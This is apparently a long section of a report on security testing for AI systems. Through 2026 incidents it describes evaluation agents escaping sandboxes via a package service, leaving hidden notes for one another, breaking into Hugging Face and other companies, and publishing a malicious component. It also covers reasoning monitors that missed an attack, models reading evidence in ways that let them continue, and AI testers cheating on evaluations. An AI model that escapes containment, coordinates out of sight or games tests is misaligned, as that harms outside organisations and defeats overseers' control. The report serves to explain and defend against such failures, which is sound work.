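The same rule makes a sample much more useful. Suppose the company tests six of its 24 endpoints and, if any fails, tests the other 18. If two endpoints are faulty, testing only the six finds both 5% of the time. With the follow-up, the company finds both 45% of the time and runs 14 tests on average. It still misses both 55% of the time, because the rule has no effect when all six pass, and six passes are no stronger evidence than before that the other endpoints are secure.

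### What to compare before relying on a similar part

Before the company relies on the developer API's result, it should compare how the two interfaces actually run, not just their documents. The documents for the steel in Richmond's elbow and the steel in the section next to it were probably hard to tell apart, although one steel contained 16 times as much silicon as the other.

| Difference | What to find out | How the batch API might differ |
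|---|---|---|
| Code | Do both run the same version, with the same repairs? | It still uses last year's password check |
| Settings | Are the live settings the same? | An engineer removed its limit on requests so that large jobs could finish |
| Access rights | What could each one reach if it misbehaved? | It can open every customer's files |
| Age | Which rules were in force when engineers built it? | It is older than the rule that each request must name a customer |
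| Owner | Who hears about faults and installs repairs? | Another team runs it and doesn't receive the developer API's fault reports |

Age matters because standards change. Most carbon steel pipe that refineries bought after the mid-1980s probably has enough silicon, so a clean reading from a newer pipe is poor evidence about an older one. Ownership also matters, because if two interfaces are identical today but have different owners, a repair may reach only one of them. An interface that nobody uses also has no customers to complain when it behaves oddly.

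A test result can apply to a similar part even if the two parts differ in some ways. If the batch API runs in a different city but uses the same password check, the location probably doesn't affect whether one customer can open another's files. It could matter a lot for a different boundary, such as who can physically reach the server. The company should compare the interfaces separately for each boundary and write down why it thinks any remaining difference is harmless. If nobody can give a reason, the batch API needs its own test.

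### When testing a sample is sound

Sampling works well when the cause of failure affects all the parts in much the same way. CSB notes that most kinds of damage that affect a whole line of pipe thin it at a similar rate, so measurements at a few points can represent the whole line. The method failed at Richmond because differences in silicon content made some pieces thin faster than others. A company with 200 sandboxes can reasonably test a handful if software creates all of them from the same master copy, engineers can't change them individually, and an automatic check confirms that they still match.

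The company uses that automatic check, which takes little effort, to look in every sandbox for the few properties that could make one behave differently. It reserves the more laborious attempts to break out for a small number of sandboxes. Inspectors at the Richmond refinery could have done something similar by analysing the silicon in every component once. They would then have known which components to watch, and could have measured the rest less often.

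The harm one bad part can do also matters. If the company wants to know how often the agent misreads an invoice, it can test a random sample of invoices and accept that some errors remain. But one faulty endpoint could expose every customer's files, so the company needs all 24 to be sound, and it can't infer that from a clean sample of six.

Where sampling isn't good enough and full testing costs too much, engineers may be able to remove the differences between the parts. They could send every request, whether from the developer API or the batch API, through one shared program that checks which files the customer may open. Testers could then concentrate on that program and confirm that no endpoint bypasses it. The shared program would become a single point of failure, so the company would have to test it more thoroughly than any of the checks it replaced.

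## Similar AI environments and interfaces with different protection

An AI developer often runs the same model in several places, such as a public product, a training run and an internal evaluation. The model has similar capabilities in each, but the safeguards around it may differ. In 2026, models from four developers got onto the internet from evaluations the developers thought were closed, and broke into other organisations' systems. The developers' reports let readers compare what the developers had tested with what they had relied on without testing.

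### What OpenAI had tested

In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The AI agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

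*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents got around its restrictions by combining previously unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox could reach. OpenAI hosted this service itself, using the commercial product Artifactory, so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet, but the service was connected to the internet to fetch that software. The post doesn't explain whether the sandbox tests had included the package service.

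According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. Testing only the direct connection would have missed this route. Similarly, a test of the example company's network filter does not cover its package service.

The sandbox also failed in part. According to OpenAI's report, two agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. Before that report, the technology news site The Stack had concluded from OpenAI's first disclosures that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem, which now looks too generous. The Stack also describes a 1 July talk in which an OpenAI engineer recommended microVMs, a stronger kind of sandbox that gives each agent its own operating-system kernel. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for this research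 environment only on 20 July, which suggests that some of its workloads had been running in something weaker.

The package service also sat on a second boundary, the one between agents. OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, but many sandboxes used the same login for the service, and agents left notes there for one another. One agent also replaced a stored component with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used the altered copy.

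*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages through the service. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

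### The warnings and the restart

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Its technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and some of the notes | The leaders who later handle the July outage don't learn what the notes mean |
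| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service breaks down, and responders find that an intruder has administrator access | OpenAI takes the service offline, cancels credentials and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | An alarm on 19 July leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations |

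OpenAI's post lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, a day after the report's date for the restart. Whichever date is right, the repaired service kept the agents off the internet for about a day at most.

The repairs fixed the flaws OpenAI had found, so a test of those same routes on 7 July would probably have found nothing, like a test of Optus's repaired main domain. But sandboxes could still reach the service, and the service could still reach the internet. Agents had just taken over the service, which was a strong reason to look for other routes before restarting. The agents were also better prepared than those OpenAI had designed the environment for, because the research model had trained during the weeks when the notes and internet access were available.

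The company had most of the information it needed, but the people who decided about the restart didn't have all of it. Responders had connected the notes to an evaluation on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders who handled the outage still didn't know that agents were using the service to communicate, or why it mattered. OpenAI's post says some of the early signals *should* have triggered an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they *could* have.

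Other signs pointed to activity outside OpenAI. In May, agents in two training runs used Hugging Face accounts whose login details were exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the later run to the July attack. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that OpenAI has since disclosed another May intrusion, into RubyGems, a public service that distributes software components.

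Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### Safeguards that the evaluation lacked

Customers use OpenAI's models with several layers of protection. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and a *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, limits what it can do. Classifiers block dangerous requests, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI left these out of the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it leaves containment as the main protection.

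OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. The company used it to compare the simple prompts it gives research models with the prompt and harness from its public products. The public setup could cut the rate of these attacks more than 100-fold, which is the clearest measurement of how much protection the evaluation lacked.

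The exact size is uncertain. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of runs or the starting rate with the result. Both accounts also use the word "can", which suggests a best case. The accounts differ about the harness. The post names ChatGPT's, while the report names ChatGPT's in one place and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another.

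Even a true 100-fold drop might not have prevented the incident. Suppose half of all agents would attack an outside system under the research setup, so 0.5% would do so under the public one. Among 1,200 agents, six would still attack on average. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 99.8%. An agent that found a way out could then leave instructions for the others.

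OpenAI also tested its current monitors on records of the incident and says they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June an alarm went off and responders found the right evaluation, but the evaluation kept running.

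### Difficult tasks in the same sandbox

The protection also depended on which tasks the agents were trying to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

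Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the exchange. OpenAI hadn't assigned tasks or effort as an experiment on sandbox security, so these figures can't separate the effect of the task from that of reasoning effort. An agent stuck on an unsolved task would spend longer on it and have more time to probe the sandbox for weaknesses.

A sandbox trial with short, solvable tasks could pass hundreds of times because the agents have little reason to look for a way out. Testers would learn little from it about how secure the same sandbox is, with identical settings, when an agent spends many hours on a task that has no solution. An early example came from training on 8 May, when the agent that tried to get out was working on a spreadsheet task it couldn't finish without the internet. OpenAI hadn't meant to make that task impossible.

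### Criticism of the package service

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents didn't need a live connection to a package service. In his design, an agent would request a component from a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put it in a place that the sandbox could read but not change. He also said that high-security tests often use a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

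His design would probably have removed the notes as well as the route to the internet, because agents could no longer write anything to the service. The drawback is that an agent that needs an unusual component has to wait until someone supplies it. OpenAI wrote in its report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. After the incident, it removed Artifactory from this research environment entirely, so it evidently decided the old balance was wrong.

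Keirstead also thought that nobody had been monitoring the environment. OpenAI's later report shows that he was only partly right, since monitoring tools had raised alarms in June and early July. The bigger weaknesses were what the tools covered and how staff responded.

The programmer Willison (2026) notes that an update to Artifactory from its maker, JFrog, lists eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. Other companies that host Artifactory presumably had the same flaws until they installed the update. A company with no connection to OpenAI's evaluations therefore had a reason to check its own package service, even if it had never caused an incident.

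### Four developers and one evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. All three happened in evaluations run with Irregular, an outside company that tests how well AI models can hack. Incidents at three other developers turned out to involve Irregular too:

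| Developer | Model | Systems it entered | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of several organisations, in four incidents | 30 July for three incidents, later for the fourth |
| OpenAI | One of its models | A real website with the same name as a fictional target | Early August |
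| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Those of one outside company | By early August |
| Google | A version of Gemini | Those of three companies | September |

Willison quotes OpenAI's account of its incident at Irregular, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* describes Meta's incident there. The eSecurity Planet article also lists the Hugging Face attack as the first of three incidents that share a supply-chain problem. This is misleading because OpenAI itself ran the evaluation involved in that attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later described its incident at Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

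At Irregular, models could reach the internet without finding an unknown flaw. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the review in July. The earliest known incident dates from January, so the problem went unnoticed for about six months. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Before the review, both companies could have pointed to a long record without a known incident.

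Anthropic's search also shows how easily a sample can miss such a problem. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. The search left out a set of similar records, in which Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records of all kinds and found no further case as serious.

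An engineer could have found the open connection without reading thousands of records, by trying to reach a harmless website from each test machine before the evaluation started. Anthropic now says that careful checks of every internet path would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), calls such precautions "basic control measures".

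### Whether the failures had a common cause

The incidents at Irregular meet the definition of a common-cause failure, because several developers' isolation failed for the same reason. In ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, an Irregular spokesperson describes Meta's case as the "exact same" problem that had already come to light. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular said much the same about Google and added that it had told all the affected developers in late July.

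*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the events at four AI developers suggest a problem with a supplier, because they share one badly configured test environment. If the developers had separately lost control of their models, that would suggest a problem with the models.

Suppose any evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving an internet connection open by mistake. Four developers using unrelated evaluators would all have the problem about once in 160,000 cases, but four sharing one evaluator and one setup would all have it once in 20. The four failures are therefore weak evidence about how often evaluators in general make this mistake, but much better evidence that a developer shouldn't count its competitors' experience with the same evaluator as an independent check.

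Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He says a shared root cause doesn't make several events one incident, and notes that Irregular's own post mentions many different incidents at several organisations.

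Anthropic's account supports Woodward. Its first three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and the models did different things:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software component, which 15 real systems installed.
- The research model couldn't reach its target, looked at roughly 9,000 others and broke into one.

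All three required the open connection, but only the first depended on the name. Names also matched in OpenAI's and Google's cases, so at least three developers shared a second cause.

The proposed fixes should therefore vary in effectiveness. According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut internet access for all the models it tests, which addresses the shared cause. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* lists other fixes, including more manual review and repeated checks for matching names. A name check would not have helped with the malicious component or the 9,000 targets.

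It is also unclear how the matching name got into the test. Irregular blamed a human mistake, said that the real website wasn't widely known, and warned that someone can register a matching website after a test is written. Woodward objects that these are three causes and only one can apply. The first two could both be true, since an engineer can easily overlook an obscure website. But repeated checks are the right remedy mainly if the website appeared after the test was written, and Irregular didn't say whether it had.

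The Hugging Face attack wasn't part of this common-cause failure, because OpenAI's agents had to defeat the package service, while the models at Irregular used a connection that was already open. Both environments gave models hacking tasks with some of the usual safeguards off, and both lacked monitoring that would stop an attack in time. These similarities explain why a failed boundary did so much harm in both places, but changing the setup at Irregular wouldn't have protected OpenAI.

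### The same model under different conditions

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to an operational failure. It suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now says that this account relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, and that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

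Anthropic ran experiments that restarted a model from a point in the original record, sometimes after changing the information it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack significantly reduced how often Opus 4.7 attacked. The two models can't be compared fairly because they received different kinds of hints, but the results give developers no reason to assume that a warning that restrains one model will restrain another.

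The research model at first looked like the encouraging case because it stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it, the model continued the attack on most of the other attempts, and Anthropic now thinks the original result may have been luck. Google says in Gemini's favour that it stopped in all three of its incidents. Three runs are too few to show how reliably it stops, so Google would need to repeat them before relying on this as a safeguard.

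Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, with a task that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. The difference was measured in one artificial setting, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to real systems.

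The company then tried its safeguards on records of the first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers from the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for the automatic mode of its coding product | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

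The last monitor failed because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. OpenAI found similar monitors very effective on its own incident, possibly because its agents had often written openly about attacking other systems. Monitors that do the same job may therefore work on one developer's records but fail on another's.

### Which differences mattered

The evidence for these differences varies in strength. Some appear in the records of the incidents, the developers measured others afterwards, and some are explanations that still need testing:

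| Difference | Kind of evidence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The direct connection was closed, but the package service offered another route | Recorded | The controls blocked an agent, which then got out through the service |
| The prompt promised no internet access, but the machine had it | Recorded | Anthropic confirmed the open connection |
| Public products had a prompt and harness that the evaluation lacked | Measured afterwards | A drop of more than 100-fold, in preliminary experiments |
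| Some tasks had no known solution | Measured, but not in an experiment | 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those in the agents' notes |
| Monitors covered other settings but not the evaluation | Replayed afterwards | The monitors flag most, but not all, of the recorded behaviour |
| Training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings | Explanation | The behaviour increased during training, but OpenAI says only that this may have contributed |

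The two recorded differences should count most when another company decides what to test, because they don't depend on a theory of why a model behaved as it did and an engineer can look for both with ordinary tools. The explanation about training may be just as important for preventing such behaviour, but no outside company can check it in its own system.

The example company's test copy of its system is probably one of these environments, and an engineer may have switched off the approval check there to save time. Because the copy contains no real contracts, it would rank low for leaks of customers' files. But if the agent in the copy can reach the package service that customers' live sandboxes use, it could alter a component that those sandboxes then install. The company should list the copy as a separate environment, record which safeguards are off, and either give the copy its own package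 service or rank its connection to the shared service as high as the live system's connection.

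## How often to test and what should trigger a new test

Once the example company has tested its package service, it has to decide when to test it again. Testing more often costs more money but shortens the time a broken safeguard stays in use. If the company can roughly estimate the cost of testing and the cost of leaving a broken safeguard in use, it can calculate the cheapest interval between tests.

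### The cheapest interval

Let c be the cost of one test, T the time between tests in years, and λ the yearly rate at which the safeguard fails silently. Let K be the average cost of a year in which the safeguard is broken and nobody knows. The company spends c/T a year on tests. The safeguard is down for about λT/2 of the time, so undetected failures cost λTK/2 a year. The total yearly cost is:

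c/T + λTK/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λK/2, equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2c / (λK))

Suppose outside testers charge $20,000 to test the network filter, and the filter fails silently about once in five years (λ = 0.2). If a year with the filter open would cost the company $10 million, the cheapest interval is about 52 days. If it would cost only $100,000, perhaps because the sandbox holds no customer files, the cheapest interval is about 17 months.

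For the $10 million case, the yearly costs are:

| Interval | Tests | Undetected failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $1,043,000 | $19,000 | $1,062,000 |
| 1 month | $240,000 | $83,000 | $323,000 |
| 52 days | $141,000 | $141,000 | $283,000 |
| 3 months | $80,000 | $250,000 | $330,000 |
| 1 year | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 |

Weekly and yearly tests are about equally wasteful here. The total hardly changes for intervals between one and three months, so the company doesn't need precise values for λ and K. If it underestimates K by a factor of four, it will choose an interval twice as long as it should and pay 25% more than necessary.

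If automation cuts the cost of a test from $20,000 to $200, the cheapest interval falls from 52 days to about five. The interval is proportional to the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs a hundredth as much should run ten times as often. Yearly spending on tests therefore falls from $141,000 to $14,000, and so does the cost of undetected failures.

### What the formula leaves out

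The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If it finds only a share C of them, the cheapest interval is √(2c/(CλK)), or 58 days at 80% coverage. A test with lower coverage should run less often because each run finds fewer faults.

The formula also assumes that losses build up evenly over time, so 20 days with an open filter cost twice as much as ten. But an attacker may copy every file within an hour of finding the filter open. Suppose attackers try the filter at random moments, once every three days on average, and the first to find it open takes everything. Testing every 52 days would then catch only about 6% of failures before an attacker did, compared with 49% for testing every five days and 85% for testing daily. If attackers are this persistent, a $20,000 test every 52 days would usually come too late, and the company would do better to buy a small check that runs constantly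 or a second safeguard behind the filter.

Repair time and the damage that tests can do are also missing, and both matter more when tests are frequent. The most serious omission is any variation in λ. A filter may work for years while nobody changes it, then fail when an engineer edits its rules.

### Changes that void a result

If the company tests the filter every 52 days and an engineer changes a rule the day after a test, any new fault stays in place for 51 days. A *trigger* is an event that makes a new test due immediately, regardless of the schedule.

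Testing after every change would be expensive, but the company can calculate which changes justify a test. A fault that appears at a random point in the 52 days between tests lasts 26 days on average, which costs about $707,000 if a year-long fault would cost $10 million. A $20,000 test right after a change is therefore worth its price if the change has more than about a 3% chance of causing such a fault in the filter. For a $200 test, the threshold is 0.03%, which almost any edit to the rules would exceed.

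The company's list might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same model | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Sandbox, package service and approval check |
| More computing per task | The agent may work on a spreadsheet for eight hours instead of one | Sandbox and package service |
| New tool | The agent gets a web browser | All routes from the agent to the internet |
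| New permission | The batch API can now open archived files | Separation between customers |
| New or updated component | An update to the mail library | Email connector and approval check |
| New supplier | The document store moves to another cloud provider | Separation between customers; engineers' access |
| Repair | Engineers fix a flaw in the package service | The same flaw, ways round the fix, and similar parts |
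| Failure elsewhere | The maker of the package service announces a flaw | Package service, including the one in the test copy |
| Higher stakes | A hospital starts to upload patient records | Everything that protects the document store |

In the last row, K has risen, so the company should also shorten the regular interval.

A new version of a model is a reason to test again, just as a new model is. This trigger is easy to overlook because companies tend to treat new versions as maintenance. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when it received a later version. That version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

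The same model can also do more when it has more computing power for each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes another simulated attack, on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If the example company's sandbox withstood an agent limited to two million tokens, that result no longer applies once the limit rises to 50 million.

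A trigger works only if somebody notices the change. A supplier may replace a model without changing its name, and a package service may deliver a new version of a component overnight, as happened to users of LiteLLM in March 2026. The company can reduce this problem by locking every model and component to an exact version, where suppliers allow it, so that new versions are installed only after an engineer approves them. The software that installs the change can then start the test automatically, which is more reliable than expecting an engineer to remember.

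Some changes will still go unnoticed. Nobody recorded the debugging connection that an engineer opened into the sandbox last spring, so it could not have triggered a test. The best reason to also test on a schedule is that scheduled tests don't depend on anyone knowing that something changed.

### The growth of AI hacking ability

λ can also rise when the company changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. AISI measures how long a hacking task AI models can complete. It estimates how long each task in its collection would take a human expert and then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

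In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or part of a faster trend, and its list of publications includes no later estimate.

The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any single one changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less reliable for long tasks, because only six tasks in the collection take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI's tasks are now too easy to show the model's limit.

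The token limit matters even more. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length for the best models from roughly two hours to 14 hours and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A well-funded attacker can buy the extra tokens, so the steeper trend is the right one to plan with.

New hacking abilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. According to AISI, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. When a closed model shows a jump in hacking ability, the company could give itself four months to retest the interfaces that outsiders can reach.

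Nobody knows how to convert these measurements into a failure rate for a network filter. The next table only illustrates what would happen if λ started at 0.2 and grew exactly as fast as the length of the tasks, with a test costing $20,000 and a K of $10 million. The last row assumes a trend 60% steeper than a doubling every 4.7 months, a figure that AISI doesn't itself give.

| λ doubles every | λ after one year | Cheapest interval after one year |
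|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 | 52 days |
| 8 months | 0.57 | 31 days |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 21 days |
| 2.9 months | 3.4 | 13 days |

The assumption is probably too pessimistic for a filter. Many failures come from engineers' mistakes, which don't become more common just because attackers improve. If mistakes account for half of the original 0.2 and only the other half doubles every 4.7 months, the interval after a year is 28 days instead of 21. AISI's tasks also lack active defenders, and AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

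Better attackers may also find an open filter sooner, which raises K. Running last year's test every 21 days wouldn't help against methods it doesn't include, so AISI's measurements are a stronger argument for updating the test than for repeating it. A company that uses an AI model to attack its own sandbox should switch to a newer model when one appears and give it a realistic token budget. If the model is still making progress when its tokens run out, a clean result shows only that an attack with that budget failed.

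### What current rules require

Few rules set how often AI systems must be tested, but payment companies and banks have had to test similar safeguards for years. Illinois will soon require audits of the largest AI developers.

| Rule | Who must comply | Schedule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, separation of networks | Organisations that isolate card data from their other networks | Test every 12 months, or every six for service providers | Any change to the separation |
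| PCI DSS, separation of customers | Providers that serve several customers on shared systems | Test every six months | None in this requirement |
| DORA, ordinary tests | Financial firms in the EU | Test critical systems at least once a year | Larger changes, upgrades and incidents |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Financial firms that the authorities select | Test at least every three years | The authority can change the frequency |
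| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Audit every year from 2028 | A public report for each new or substantially modified model |

PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks* reproduces the requirement from the current version, 4.0.1. "CDE" means the systems that handle card data. The standard requires testers to cover every method of separation in use and confirm that it isolates those systems from all systems outside the standard's scope. At the example company, this would cover the package service as well as the network filter.

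The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* confirms the six-month interval for service providers, which must also test after any change. The requirement closest to the example company's situation applies to providers with several customers on shared systems. According to WithPCI, these providers have also had to test the separation between customers every six months since 31 March 2025. If a test costs $20,000 and λ is 0.2, the cheapest interval is six months when a year of undetected exposure costs $800,000, and 12 months when it costs $200,000. A company with more to lose should treat the standard's schedule as a minimum.

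SecurityMetrics' *New 3.2 Requirements for Penetration Testing and Segmentation* reports that most of the first-time network separation checks the company ran in one year found failures. SecurityMetrics sells these tests, and organisations that have never had one may be less secure than average. Still, the finding suggests that when an untested interface gets its first test matters more than how often it is tested afterwards.

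The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law for the financial sector. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, lists the yearly tests of critical systems and the events that call for extra ones. In a *threat-led* test, which is much larger, testers imitate real attackers' methods against the live systems behind several or all of a firm's critical functions, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The European Commission based its detailed rules for these tests on TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework. The active part of each test lasts at least 12 weeks, according to an unofficial guide, dora tlpt's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*.

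DORA's combination of large and small tests is sensible because no firm could run a 12-week attack after every software update. The large test can reveal how several weaknesses combine, while the smaller tests cover changes between large tests. Three years would be a long time to rely on the large test alone. If attackers' abilities doubled every 4.7 months, they would double more than seven times between two large tests.

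The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, an outside auditor must examine each year whether the developer has complied. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this audit requirement unique among the comparable state laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the law's biggest difference from those in California and New York.

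The auditor checks the developer against the Act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. That framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards. But the Act doesn't tell the auditor to attack anything. A developer could pass an audit in 2028 even if nobody had tried to escape its sandbox that year, as long as its framework didn't promise such a test.

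The Act's trigger also doesn't cover models used only internally. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and the developer's own framework explains what counts as substantial. Under the Act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only, so a similar evaluation wouldn't require this report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

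PCI DSS has the clearest trigger of these rules, because *any* change to the separation requires a test. "Larger" in DORA and "substantially modified" in Illinois leave room for argument, as does the EU Code of Practice for AI models, which calls for reviews "as appropriate". One small change to a filter rule can open the whole network, so the PCI DSS wording suits the example company best.

### Testing everything continuously with AI

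If AI makes tests cheap enough, a company could run them continuously instead of at set intervals. In August 2026, as part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was investing in automation that would use its own models to test "workload and network isolation boundaries continuously against simulated attacks". The announcement gives no results, no estimate of coverage and no date by which the tests will run everywhere.

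The July incident suggests that the idea could work. Agents got past the rebuilt package service within about a day. If OpenAI had set similar agents to attack a closed copy of the environment before the restart, those agents might have found the flaw first. They would have needed about as much ability and computing power as the agents in the evaluation.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some direct evidence on the cost of testing. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to attack a copy of their own research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a previously unknown five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

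Staff time was the larger cost. AISI's simplest method, asking a model to review the source code, took little effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which, so the method took more human time than any other. If each automated test costs the example company $200 in computing and $2,000 in engineers' time, the cheapest interval between tests of the filter is 17 days rather than five.

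#### Coverage

Even continuous tests can miss faults if their coverage is narrow. AISI found that different models had different strengths, so a company that always tests with the same model may keep missing the same faults. OpenAI plans to use its own models, but an attacker may use someone else's. Varying the model, the starting access and the instructions would probably find more faults than running one combination every hour.

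An AI tester's report may also be wrong. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. For example, an agent that is supposed to break through the approval check might find the test's answer in a file and report success. Engineers should therefore ask for evidence they can reproduce and plant known faults to see whether the agent finds them.

The agent should also have the same access as code in a real sandbox, including the login for the package service. Otherwise it may test little more than the network filter.

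#### Repair

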